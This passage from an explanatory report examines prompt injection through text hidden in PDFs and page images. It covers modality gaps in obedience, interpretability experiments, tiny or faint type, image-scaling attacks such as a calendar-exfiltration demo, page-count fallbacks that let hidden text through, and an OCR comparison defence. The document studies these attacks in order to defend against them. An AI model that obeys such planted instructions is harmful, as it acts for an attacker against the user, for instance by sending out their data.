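The researchers left the part of each model that processes pixels unchanged, so changes to that part can't explain why the models became more vulnerable to instructions in images. The simplest explanation is that the models learned to treat words in pictures as requests. However, any extra practice at following instructions might have made them more obedient, and the researchers did not train a comparison group on the same prompts as text. They also did not report how often the retrained models obeyed commands in text, so we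 don't know how much of the modality gap remained.

### Does the same thing happen with speech?

If models obey text because of how they were trained, instructions in other kinds of input, such as speech, should carry less weight too. Zhang and colleagues converted the DirectInject documents to speech and gave two models the recordings without a transcript. The attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. The 50.5% is probably too low, because the service rejected one of the seven attack wordings before the model received it. Both models still answered most of the user's questions correctly from the recordings.

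Models also give speech less weight than text when the two disagree about facts. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) played models a recording and gave them a written version with one detail changed, such as the number of cats. Billa told the models to answer from the recording and warned them that the written version might be wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash still followed the written version 16.6% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 23.2% of the time. When Billa replaced the recording with an accurate transcript, so that the models compared two texts, these rates dropped to 1.6% and 0.9%.

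Gemini answered 97.2% of the questions correctly from the recording alone, so a failure to understand the audio doesn't explain the preference for text. Billa also retrained parts of a third model, Ultravox. Retraining the language model made Ultravox follow the misleading text less often, while retraining only the component that passes audio to the language model made it do so more often. This suggests that the preference arises in how the language model weighs its inputs.

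Other results are mixed. *Do What I Say* (2026) found that models consistently performed better with written than with spoken instructions on tasks requiring a written answer. But in *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), spoken instructions made models more likely to go along with a user's mistaken claim. Speech can therefore influence models more than text does in some situations, particularly when it comes from the user rather than a document.

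### Following a command through the model

Researchers can also look for a command inside an open model. A language model processes its input in layers. In each layer, every token has a *state*, a list of numbers that the model updates using information from other tokens. In *activation patching*, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some states from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If it does, those states help determine the output.

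In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026), researchers averaged a model's states from runs where it had resisted a planted command. They inserted this average at the last token of the prompt in runs where the model was obeying, and counted how often it switched to resisting. Liu and colleagues instead patched the states at the command itself, and compared text with images.

They paired each document with a version in which a neutral description replaced the command. They ran Qwen on the neutral version, but adjusted its states at the position of the description to match those from the version with the command. Qwen sometimes carried out the missing command. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect, nor did the same change elsewhere in the document. The adjustment worked for all three kinds of command in both text and images, but its effect was weaker in images.

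The researchers next tried to change a detail of the command. They put two random codes in a document, with a command to use one of them, and patched in states from a run in which the command named the other code. The patch often made Qwen switch to the other code with text, but never with images. Yet in 98.4% of image runs, a simple classifier could identify the code named in the command from the states there. Qwen had encoded the right code at the command, but its answer must have relied on a copy somewhere else.

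### Blocking the command's own position

Liu and colleagues used *attention blocking* to find that copy. Attention lets a model use information from one token when processing another. The researchers stopped every other token, in all 36 layers, from drawing on the tokens where the command appeared. The table shows how often Qwen still produced exactly the required output.

| Blocked | Text, append | Text, format | Image, append | Image, format |
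|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 83.3% | 53.1% | 79.2% |
| The command | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| An equal amount of other content | 93.8% | 86.5% | 49.0% | 80.2% |
| The whole page with the command | Not tested | Not tested | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Blocking the command stopped Qwen from obeying it when it was written as text but made little difference when it was in an image. Information about the command had apparently spread to visual tokens elsewhere on the page. This can happen because Qwen's vision encoder compares patches from across the page before the language model receives them, so a visual token for an empty margin can contain information about a sentence in the middle of the page.

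Another experiment confirmed this. With the command still blocked, the researchers replaced the page's other visual tokens with those from a second page, which was identical except that its command named the other code. Qwen then gave exactly the response it gave to the second page. The pixels outside the command were the same on both pages, so these tokens could differ only because the vision encoder had spread information about the command into them.

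A defence inside a model that blocks the tokens of a suspicious sentence could therefore work for text but fail for an image, where the sentence's content may remain in the rest of the page. The result comes from one fairly small model, though, and others may process pages differently.

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) points to one possible reason why commands have less influence in images. It compared how three models handled tasks such as counting and arithmetic when these were presented as text and as images. On average, the two versions shared only 18% of the model components that mattered. The model's internal states for the image came to resemble those for the text only in later layers, perhaps too late to influence the answer fully. Copying these later states back into earlier layers closed about a third of the accuracy gap between the two versions.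 Commands in images might have less effect if they also take longer to reach a form the model can use, but the study did not test commands.

### Will the protection last?

If training produces much of the modality gap, further training could remove it. Zhang and colleagues predict that the gap will shrink as models learn to follow instructions in images, either because vendors intend it or as a side effect of teaching models to operate screens. An agent that uses apps has to act on words in screenshots, such as a request to fill in a form. Vendors are improving this skill. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports gains in computer use over the previous model.

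This is still a prediction. To test it, researchers would have to give a model the same commands as text and as images, before and after it learned to use screens. Existing studies of screen-operating agents do not make that comparison. The five agents in *MIRAGE* obeyed planted content on the screen in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases, but we don't know how often they would have obeyed it as text.

A model can resist an attacker's commands very well in one setting and still be vulnerable on a screen. VentureBeat, citing a February 2026 system card, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts at an attack in a coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. Both figures were measured without extra safeguards. The tasks were different, so the results don't show that images made the attack more effective.

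A smaller gap between text and images could be a good sign, because the model may have learned to ignore planted commands in text, as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 already do in most fixed tests. Developers therefore need to measure how often a new model obeys commands in images, as well as the size of the gap.

Training on images can also make models safer if it includes instructions they should refuse. In *Seeing Through Conflicts*, Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026) trained a small Qwen model on requests shown as images, with typed rules in the system prompt. They compared training in which the requests never broke the rules with training in which half of them did and the model was rewarded for following the rules instead. They then tested both trained models on a jailbreak that splits a harmful request between an image and text. The attack succeeded 27.0% of the time on the untrained model with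 the same safety prompt, 22.6% after training without conflicts, and 7.4% after training with them.

However, this training treats words in an image as coming from the user. That is reasonable when users photograph their own requests, but wrong for the bookkeeper's invoice, where the supplier wrote the footer. A model could learn to put its developer's rules above everything in an image and still obey a footer that doesn't break those rules. To protect the bookkeeper, training would also have to teach the model that words on a page may come from someone with no authority to instruct it.

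## Can text be in the page image and still escape the human reader?

Yes, because rendering removes only text that leaves no mark on the page. Text that is too small or faint for the bookkeeper to notice stays in the page image. Liu and Ming hid text with 11 of their extraction gaps. Nine of these leave no mark in the image, for example because the text is unpainted, fully transparent or covered by something else. The other two shrink or squeeze the letters until nobody can read them, but the viewer still paints them.

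Visibility is therefore a matter of degree, and people and models differ in what they can read. A person can zoom in on a PDF, while a model usually gets each page at a fixed size. The ingestion pipeline also has to render the same page that the user sees. If it renders the full sheet but the user's viewer crops the margins, only the model sees the text in them.

### How small is too small?

Type sizes are in points, with 72 points to the inch. A US letter page is 8.5 inches wide, so a page image 1,280 pixels wide has about 151 pixels per inch. At that resolution, 1-point type is about 2 pixels high and 6-point type about 13. These heights include space for the tails of letters such as g. In a typical font, a capital letter takes up roughly 70% of the height, or about 1.5 pixels in 1-point type and 9 pixels in 6-point type.

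Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured the smallest capitals that seven current models could read half the time. Each image showed a random five-character code with a red ring around it. On small images, which the services did not shrink, the limit was between 4 and 6 pixels for every model. Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, got similar results with computer-generated eye charts. Most models read at least 90% of the characters correctly down to about 5 pixels, but at 4 pixels even GPT-6 Astra read only 27%.

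Therefore, in a 1,280-pixel page image, 1-point type is far too small for these models to read, but 6-point type is easily large enough. The smallest readable point size depends on how many pixels the service allows. Claude models before version 4.7 accept up to 1,568 visual tokens per image, and later ones accept 4,784. The table applies Claude Sonnet 5.5's limit of 4.2 pixels to a letter page at three widths.

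| Width of page image | Pixels per inch | 1-point type | 6-point type | Smallest type read half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 952 pixels (older Claude limit) | 112 | 1.6 pixels | 9 pixels | 3.9 points |
| 1,280 pixels | 151 | 2.1 pixels | 13 pixels | 2.9 points |
| 1,688 pixels (newer Claude limit) | 199 | 2.8 pixels | 17 pixels | 2.2 points |

People with normal (20/20) eyesight can just make out letters that span five minutes of arc. At a reading distance of 40 cm, that is a capital letter about 0.6 mm high, or roughly 2.4-point type. So a model with the newer limit can read print about as small as a person can read on paper.

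On a screen, the model may be able to read smaller text than the human can. If the bookkeeper views a whole letter page in a window 1,000 pixels high, she sees it at 91 pixels per inch, a lower resolution than any in the table. A line of 4-point type could look like a grey smudge to her and still be readable to the model. She could zoom in, but she would need a reason to look there.

Sharper images let the model read even smaller text. According to Vohra and Xu, GPT-6.1 Sol receives images at full size by default unless they need more than 30,000 patches. A letter page at 500 pixels per inch needs about 22,900, so it would arrive at full size. Capitals in 1-point type would then be nearly 5 pixels high, which is about the smallest size Sol can read. Type that small is well below what a person can read without magnification.

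These limits apply to reading a code that the model has been told to read. A model could overlook a line of tiny print on an invoice because no red ring marks it. However, ordinary words are easier to guess than random characters.

### Do models obey type that small?

A model needs larger letters to use text than to recognize it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on questions it could answer correctly from text. Its recognition rate rose from 49% to 86% as the characters grew from 9 to 15 pixels. But at 15 pixels it answered only 64% of the questions correctly from the image, and it needed 24 pixels to reach 81%.

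Besides comparing text with images, Balakrishnan and colleagues varied the font size from 6 to 28 pixels on images 1,024 pixels square. The table shows how often four models complied with the requests.

| Type size | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral-Large-3 | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| 10 pixels | 6.4% | 21.6% | 73.5% | 43.1% |
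| 20 pixels | 7.7% | 16.4% | 73.8% | 48.2% |
| 28 pixels | 5.7% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 46.0% |

Most of the increase comes between 6 and 10 pixels, and type larger than that makes little difference. In a blog post about the tests, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues say models begin to read reliably at around 8 to 10 pixels. Capitals in 6-pixel type are a little over 4 pixels high, so this roughly agrees with the eye exams.

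However, these were harmful requests, and the typed prompt told the model to follow the instructions in the image. A line planted in an invoice would have to divert the model from the bookkeeper's own question. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by adding a line to scanned document pages and asking an ordinary question about each document. Its adaptive attack got Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each to call the attacker's chosen tool in 47% of cases. With text only 8 pixels high, the rates fell to 7% and 5%, respectively. The smaller text barely changed the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been 85%, so the danger of tiny text could depend heavily on the assistant.

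The page image's resolution matters for the same reason. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed more replace commands when the page image was wider or the type was larger. They also tested the two changes together and found that extra resolution mattered most when the type was small. Even the smallest type they tested was far larger than the tiny print discussed above, and they did not test a small command on a page of normal text.

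Qwen also answered ordinary questions less well from coarse images. A developer who lowers the resolution enough to make a 4-point command unreadable also makes a 4-point payment term unreadable.

### Faint text

Text also needs a minimum contrast with its background to affect a model. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) planted text in photographs in colours very close to the background. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a difference of 8 swayed the model in 27% to 41% of trials, depending partly on how often the text was repeated. With a difference of 32, the rate was 69% to 77%.

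Grey text 8 levels darker than a white page would have a contrast ratio of about 1.07 to 1, and text 32 levels darker about 1.3 to 1. Web accessibility guidelines recommend at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. Many people would miss the fainter text, though a plain page may not give the same results as a photograph.

According to *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026), text that blends into its background is harder for people to notice but also harder for the model to read and follow. In Chen and colleagues' tests on scanned documents, the lowest contrast reduced the attack success rate to zero for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was again barely affected.

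Faint text has also worked against a commercial product. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib, October 2025) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, which lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask about it. The researchers, who work for the rival browser company Brave, put instructions on a page in text that was hard for people to see. When a user took a screenshot, Comet's assistant treated the instructions as commands. The researchers published no success rate.

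They also could not tell whether Comet used OCR to extract the text before giving it to the model. This matters because models generally follow typed instructions more often than instructions in images. OCR could pick up a faint line in a page image and pass it on as ordinary text, with no sign that it was faint.

### Text that appears only when the image shrinks

A person and a model can also see different versions of the same image. AI services often shrink large images by combining or discarding pixels. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated images that look harmless at full size but show an instruction once shrunk.

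The security company made this work on several products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the Gemini command-line tool. In the command-line test, the user uploaded an ordinary-looking picture, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The tool was set to approve such actions automatically. In Vertex AI Studio, the screen kept showing the original picture, so the user could not see what the model received.

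Cisco researchers also found that small changes to an image's pixels can make some text readable to models without making it any clearer to people. They made these changes to harmful requests that had failed as blurred, rotated or tiny text. On heavily blurred images, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the 50 requests before the changes and 28% after. GPT-4o could read more of the 6-pixel text than before, but it refused most of the requests it read.

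None of these accounts demonstrates the effect on rendered PDF pages. Faint text would probably work there too, because a renderer reproduces the page's colours, and Chen and colleagues' scans are already close to PDF pages. The shrinking attack is less certain to work, because the renderer shrinks a large picture in a PDF to fit the page image, and the AI service may shrink it again. The attacker would have to anticipate both steps, and Trail of Bits had to work out how each product shrank images before attacking it. The user's PDF viewer also shrinks the picture to fit the screen, which might reveal the text.

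Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the image that the model receives. A developer who renders PDF pages can do both by producing images small enough that the service doesn't shrink them and letting the user open those images. Trail of Bits also recommends that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

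### Text that people could read but don't

An attacker may not need any of these techniques, because people often don't read text they can see. Six-point type is legible to most people and easily large enough for current models, but few people read the small print at the bottom of an invoice, and fewer still read the last annex of a 60-page contract before asking an assistant to summarize it. If the service sends every page, the model gets the annex in the same form as page one.

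Putting a command far from the relevant part of the document doesn't necessarily weaken it. When Qwen read page images, it obeyed one kind of replace command more often after Liu and colleagues moved the command farther from the passage that answered the user's question.

We also can't count on a model to find small print suspicious. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) asked models about the typography of text in images. When the researchers reduced the images to a quarter of their original scale, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did no better than chance at identifying the font size, though both still identified colours correctly more than 97% of the time. A model might therefore report the text of a tiny footer without mentioning its size, which would have made a person wary.

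### Text that people can read and models can't

People can also read text in an image that models miss. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which one phrase, drawn in thin outlines, lay over another, formed by soft shading. Ten people read the shaded phrase correctly in 96.3% of the images. Six commercial models did so in at most 1%, even when the prompt explained that there were two phrases and how to find the second. The models read the outlined phrase well, so they produced confident-looking transcripts that left out the shaded one.

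When the researchers shrank the images to 64 pixels square, neither people nor models could make out the outlines, and the models read the shaded phrase at least 93.7% of the time. Image size determined which of the two phrases the models read. The researchers suggest that stamps and watermarks over text could cause similar problems, but they did not test any.

A more common case is small print on a large page. An engineering drawing of 34 by 44 inches is four times as wide and as high as a letter page, so under the newer Claude limit it gets only about 50 pixels per inch. At that resolution, capitals in 8-point type are slightly under 4 pixels high, too small for Sonnet 5.5 to read reliably. An engineer can read them on paper or by zooming in.

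The user may get no warning that the model has missed something. Vohra and Xu asked models multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. When models answered correctly from enlarged sections but not from the whole photograph, two Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer in 43% and 48% of cases, compared with 5% and 9% for two Claude models. Sending enlarged sections of a PDF page should also help, but it would make an attacker's tiny print easier for the model to read too.

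## What does reading every page as an image cost, and when do services stop doing it?

A sharper page image lets a model read smaller print but uses more tokens. Sending Claude Sonnet 5.5 a 200-page contract as both text and page images costs about $1.90, compared with $0.80 for the text alone. On Gemini, sending both can cost less than sending the text alone. Some models also answer less accurately from images, mainly when they must copy exact strings or combine facts from different passages.

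Two consumer apps stop using page images for long documents. Claude's app stops above 100 pages. Gemini's web chat appeared to stop somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, and hidden text then reached the model, which had not happened with shorter files.

### How each vendor counts a page

Anthropic charges for each PDF page both as text and as an image. It estimates that the text takes 1,500 to 3,000 tokens per page, depending on density. The image takes one token per 28-by-28-pixel patch, so a US letter page takes 1,496 tokens at the largest size that older Claude models accept and 4,758 at the largest size for newer ones. Anthropic does not document the size at which it renders PDF pages, but in its Bedrock example, page images added about 6,000 tokens to a three-page PDF, or roughly 2,000 per page.

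OpenAI gives no figure per page. Its default changed from low to high detail with GPT-5.6, so a developer who upgrades from an older model without choosing a setting will start paying for more detailed images. The number of tokens per image also varies between models. Zhang and colleagues paid for about 700 tokens per image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels on GPT models, while the example in OpenAI's calculator gives 1,229.

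Google has the simplest scheme, charging a fixed number of image tokens per page and nothing for the extracted text. It recommends the default of 560 tokens because higher resolution rarely helps the model read standard documents.

Another of Google's web pages still gives an older figure of 258 tokens per page, which can mislead developers. In *Gemini API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Fredrik1 described sending about 1,400 pages to Gemini 2.5 Flash. At 258 tokens each, they should have used 361,200 tokens, but the service rejected them for exceeding its limit of 1,048,576, so the real average must have been at least 749 tokens per page. A reply explained that 258 was an approximate average for pages of text.

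### A 200-page contract

To compare the three kinds of ingestion, suppose that:

- the contract has 200 letter-size pages with 2,000 text tokens each, and all three vendors count its text alike
- each page image sent to Claude or an OpenAI model is 1,280 pixels wide, whether the developer or the vendor renders it
- the OpenAI model uses the patch size and multiplier from OpenAI's calculator example
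- the developer pays the standard input price, with no discounts, and the question and answer are too short to matter

At this size, a page takes 46 × 60 = 2,760 tokens on Claude and 40 × 52 × 1.2 = 2,496 on the OpenAI model. Sonnet 5.5's standard input price works out to $2 per million tokens, because Anthropic's price list gives $0.10 per million for input read from a cache, which is 0.05 times the standard price.

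| Ingestion | Claude tokens | Cost on Sonnet 5.5 | OpenAI tokens | Gemini tokens charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only | 400,000 | $0.80 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Image-only | 552,000 | $1.10 | 499,200 | 112,000 or 224,000 |
| Hybrid | 952,000 | $1.90 | 899,200 | 112,000 |

By the same method, Opus 5.5 would cost twice as much as Sonnet 5.5, and Fable 5.2 would cost four times as much. For the other two vendors, the cost is the token count multiplied by the model's input price.

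On Claude, a developer who renders the pages and sends only the images pays $1.10, compared with $1.90 for the usual hybrid ingestion, which also sends the text layer. Shrinking the images to 952 pixels wide would reduce the cost to $0.60, less than sending the text alone, but the model would then struggle to read type smaller than about 4 points.

Gemini's prices work differently. A developer who uploads a PDF pays only for the page images, while one who extracts the text and sends it separately pays for all 400,000 tokens. Rendered pages sent as ordinary images use 224,000 tokens at Gemini's default image setting and 112,000 at medium, the same number as the uploaded PDF. So at medium, removing the text layer adds no cost, although the model may read the pages less accurately without it.

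For Claude, the cost of images relative to text depends heavily on how much text each page has. At 3,000 text tokens per page, the text would cost $1.20, slightly more than the images. The pages in Anthropic's Bedrock example had only about 330 text tokens each, so images of this size would cost about eight times as much as the text.

Long contracts can also exceed size limits. Anthropic's API accepts up to 600 PDF pages per request, but only 100 for models whose context window (the most text and images they can process at once) is 200,000 tokens. The contract would need a model with a larger window. Even a million-token window would barely hold the hybrid version, and would be too small if each page image used the full 4,758 tokens.

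Follow-up questions can cost much less if the developer keeps the contract in Anthropic's cache. Reading it again on Sonnet 5.5 then costs about 10 cents for the hybrid version and 4 cents for the text. Anthropic also charges for storing the contract in the cache, but the extra cost of images becomes small for someone who asks many questions about one contract.

### Agents pay more for short texts

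Images are less efficient for an agent that uses tools, because many tools return only a line or two. When Zhang and colleagues tested Pictionary, their rendering defence, on customer-service tasks, a typical tool result took about 60 tokens as text and 700 to 1,350 as an image, depending on the model.

The total cost rose much less, by 26% to 55% across three models and two kinds of task. The instructions and tool descriptions that stay as text make up much of what an agent reads at each step.

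### How much accuracy do images cost?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether agents could still do their work when every tool result arrived as an image. They used 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported faults in real software, and 164 tasks from τ²-Bench, in which it helps a simulated customer of an airline or telecoms company. These tests included no attacks.

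| Model | Software tasks, text → image | Customer service, text → image |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% → 65.0% | 87.2% → 85.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.0% → 56.0% | 44.5% → 43.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 57.0% | 50.4% → 48.3% |

GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5 lost 10 and 9 points on the software tasks, but all three models did almost as well with images as with text on customer service. The exact size of the losses is uncertain because there were only 100 software problems. Misquoted code may be a cause. To change a file, an agent has to quote the existing code exactly so that the editing tool can find it. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the quoted code was not in the file rose from 0.8% with text to 37.4% with images. Kimi's share rose from 3.8% to 14.5%, but an agent can try again after a failed edit, and Kimi still solved as many problems as it did with text.

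Accuracy drops most on exact strings, such as account numbers, because the surrounding words don't help the model work them out. A reader can tell that "paymcnt due" should be "payment due", but can't use the rest of a sentence to tell whether an account number has six zeros or seven.

In Zhang and colleagues' transcription test, all ten models got nearly every word right, but Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano copied only about 93% of the strings containing digits, email addresses or web links correctly. Many of the errors were miscounted zeros or swapped neighbouring digits in long numbers. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no such errors. The bookkeeper could therefore get the right total from an invoice but a wrong bank account number that looks just as plausible as the right one.

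Some models also struggle to combine facts from different passages. Liu and colleagues wrote 191 questions that each required two passages from a document, and scored answers by how well their wording matched the correct answers.

| Model | Text | Image | Share of text score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.2 | 36.7 | 62% |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.7 | 77.5 | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.8 | 85.1 | 97% |
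| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.5 | 84.1 | 101% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 82.1 | 82.9 | 101% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 82.0 | 84.1 | 103% |

Three of the six models lost nothing. Qwen kept 99% of its text score on the documents' original questions, so a developer who tested it only on those questions would have missed the problem.

### Why long documents need separate pages

A developer could join all the pages into one tall picture, but the service may reject it or shrink it until the text is unreadable. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's API refused images more than 8,000 pixels tall, a height that fits about 260 lines of their text.

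They compared one tall image with square pages of 40 lines each. The tests were office tasks with long tool results that contained planted instructions. The table shows how often the models completed the user's task.

| Model | Text | One tall image | Separate pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83% | 20% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 14% | 99% |

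Using separate pages restored all of the lost performance for two models and most of it for Gemini, without making the planted instructions more effective. A PDF is already divided into pages, so the developer only needs to send each one as its own image.

Length can still cause problems after a document is split. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (Ge, 2026) tested two models on questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens, supplied as text and as page images. At the longest length, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 93.3% with text and 90.7% with images, but Kimi-K3 fell from 96.0% with text to 77.7% with images. The 200-page contract is about three times that length, so a developer should test the chosen model on documents as long as the contract.

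### Can images be cheaper than text?

Some researchers turn text into images to save money, a technique called *optical compression*. It works when a picture of a page needs fewer tokens than the words on it. Zhang and colleagues cite DeepSeek-OCR, a 2025 system that helped start this line of research, as evidence that images can hold text in up to ten times fewer tokens with almost no loss. *Glyph* (2025) reported a three- to fourfold reduction with similar performance on long documents, using a model trained to read compact page images. The models trained for *Global Context Compression with Interleaved Vision-Text Transformation* (2026) produced the first word of an answer three times as fast and used 77% less memory at fourfold compression.

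Optical compression competes with methods that don't use images. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) describes one in which a small language model condenses the text for a larger one, which recovered it with 98% accuracy at twentyfold compression. *RAGOCR* (2026) criticizes earlier optical methods for compressing passages without considering their relevance to the question.

Ge's November 2026 study found much smaller savings on general-purpose models. It compared text and images on 2,086 multiple-choice questions about articles of roughly 5,900 tokens. Ge chose the print size for each general-purpose model to limit the loss of accuracy. The last column assumes that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, a common ratio.

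| Model | Accuracy, text → image | Input compression | Output length with images | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.7% → 88.2% | 1.36× | 2.14× | +26% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91.7% → 87.0% | 1.13× | 1.53× | +17% |
| Kimi-K3 | 94.7% → 92.5% | 1.78× | 2.07× | −13% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.9% → 91.2% | 1.97× | 2.47× | −10% |
| Glyph | 79.3% → 68.1% | 1.79× | 1.13× | −21% |

Images reduced the input for every model but made the models write more, mostly in their reasoning before the answer. For Qwen and GLM, the extra output cost more than the smaller input saved. Glyph saved the most, but its accuracy fell by 11 points.

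Images are cheaper when:

(1 − 1/c) / (r − 1) > w × d / P

Here c is the input compression, r is how many times longer the output becomes, and w is the price of an output token relative to an input token. P and d are the average numbers of input and output tokens when the model reads text. For Kimi-K3, the left side is 0.41 and the right side is 0.26, so images save money. For Qwen, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.59, so images cost more, partly because Qwen already writes long answers from text.

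By the formula, images are cheaper than text for long documents with short answers. Suppose Sonnet 5.5 answers a question about the contract in 1,000 tokens from text and 3,500 from images 952 pixels wide. If its output tokens also cost five times as much as its input tokens, the longer answer adds 2.5 cents, while the images save 20 cents of input. Images are less economical for long summaries. When Ge had Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek summarize government reports, images cost 5% to 9% more than text.

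Poor legibility doesn't explain most of the extra reasoning. Kimi-K3 transcribed the page images with 99.8% of the words correct, and when Ge gave it this transcript as text, its accuracy and output length were about the same as with the original text. Sun and colleagues had found that models write much less when they read from images. Ge suggests the results may differ because models that reason explicitly respond to harder input by reasoning for longer, while other models just answer hastily.

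All of this research involves turning existing text into images. Doing this with a PDF's text layer might save tokens, but it would not keep hidden text out.

### When a long document brings hidden text back

A service that switches from images to text to save money also changes what an attacker can do. Liu and Ming found this with Gemini 3's web chat. None of their 25 extraction gaps had got past it in one-page files. They then added harmless filler pages and kept the planted text on the last page.

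| Pages in the file | Gaps that got through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 25 |
| 40 | 0 of 25 |
| 80 | 0 of 25 |
| 120 | 21 of 25 |

At 120 pages, all 11 gaps that hide text worked. The app gave the user no sign that anything had changed. It also did worse on the long file than Gemini's API had done on one-page files, where 12 gaps worked. Six of the eight font gaps worked in the long file but none worked through the API, so the app probably used different software to extract the text.

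Liu and Ming conjecture that Google switched to text to save money, since the cost of processing images grows with the number of pages. They saw only the app's answers, so they can't rule out another reason, such as speed. They tested the app in 2026 with a model that Google has since replaced, so the threshold may have changed or disappeared.

According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. The app does not accept longer PDFs.

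| Service | Page images | Text only | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 web chat, as tested | Apparently at 1, 40 and 80 pages | Apparently at 120 pages | Not tested |
| Claude app | Up to 100 pages | 101 to 1,000 pages | Over 1,000 pages |
| Claude API | Up to 600 pages, or 100 on models with smaller windows | No switch documented | Above those limits |
| Gemini API | Up to 1,000 pages | No switch documented | Over 1,000 pages |

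Gemini's web chat seemed to block hidden text in short files but lost that protection above its length threshold. Claude receives extracted text even for short files, so hidden text can reach it at any length. Above 100 pages, it also stops receiving page images, which might have revealed that the text didn't match the visible page, and it misses anything that appears only in the images, such as a signature or a stamp.

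The attacker usually decides how long the document is. A supplier can add annexes to push a contract past the length at which a service stops reading pages as images, and a long contract wouldn't look suspicious. A company that tests its assistant only with one-page files could wrongly conclude that the assistant ignores hidden text. Some test files should be as long as the longest documents the company receives, with the hidden word on the last page.

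A user can split the 200-page contract into shorter files before uploading it. Two 100-page files would stay within Claude's documented limit for visual reading. For Gemini's web chat, three files of fewer than 80 pages each would be within the range that Liu and Ming found safe, but they didn't test whether the app counts pages per file or across the whole conversation.

### Falling back without the text layer

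Developers who render pages themselves may want to switch to text for the same reason. Ge proposes starting with images and switching to text once the model's reasoning has cost as much as the images saved on input. For Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek, this reduced costs by 6% to 14% and lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The text and images in Ge's tests had the same content, but with a PDF, switching to the text layer could introduce hidden text partway through a task.

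A safer fallback is text recovered from the rendered pages. Kimi-K3 answered 94.7% of questions correctly from its own transcripts, almost the same as its score with the original text. But having the model transcribe a whole article cost about as much as answering nine questions about it from text, so model transcription makes sense only for documents that people will ask about many times. Ordinary OCR software should cost less. A developer can also split a long document into batches of images or reject documents over a set length.

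## Can comparing the two views expose hidden text?

Yes, comparing the extracted text with the page image exposes most hidden text, and software can do this before a model receives the file. One tool that does this found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them, and raised three false alarms on 3,257 research papers. However, it checked only text that resembled an instruction, so it would probably have ignored the hidden total on the bookkeeper's invoice. Comparing the views also can't expose the visible footer, because it is the same in both.

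### The basic comparison

The software works through each page in five steps:

1. Extract the text layer and record the position of each word.
2. Render the page as the user's viewer would show it.
3. Run OCR on the page image and record the position of each recognized word.
4. For each extracted word, look for the same word at the same place in the OCR result. Each recognized word can confirm only one extracted word.
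5. Join neighbouring unmatched words into runs, and flag the runs that are long enough.

Position matters because the same words can appear on a page twice, once visibly and once hidden. Murray gives the example of a paper about hidden instructions that openly quotes several of them. If a page also hid one of those instructions, software that ignored position could match the hidden copy to the visible one and fail to flag it.

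Software also has to compare the words themselves, because checking only that something is visible at the right spot can miss hidden text. Ma and colleagues devised a way for conference organizers to hide text directly beneath visible words, at the same size.

### A page with 400 visible words

Suppose a page has 400 visible words and a hidden sentence of 12 words, so its text layer contains 412. If OCR misreads 2% of the visible words, those 8 words and the 12 hidden ones, 20 in total, will have no match in the OCR output.

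A page with no hidden text can produce the same count. If the print is poor and OCR misreads 5% of the page's 400 words, 20 words will also have no match. The unmatched words are distributed differently on the two pages.

| Page | Words misread | Words hidden | Words unmatched | Longest run, typically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, clear print | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Honest, poor print | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 or 2 |
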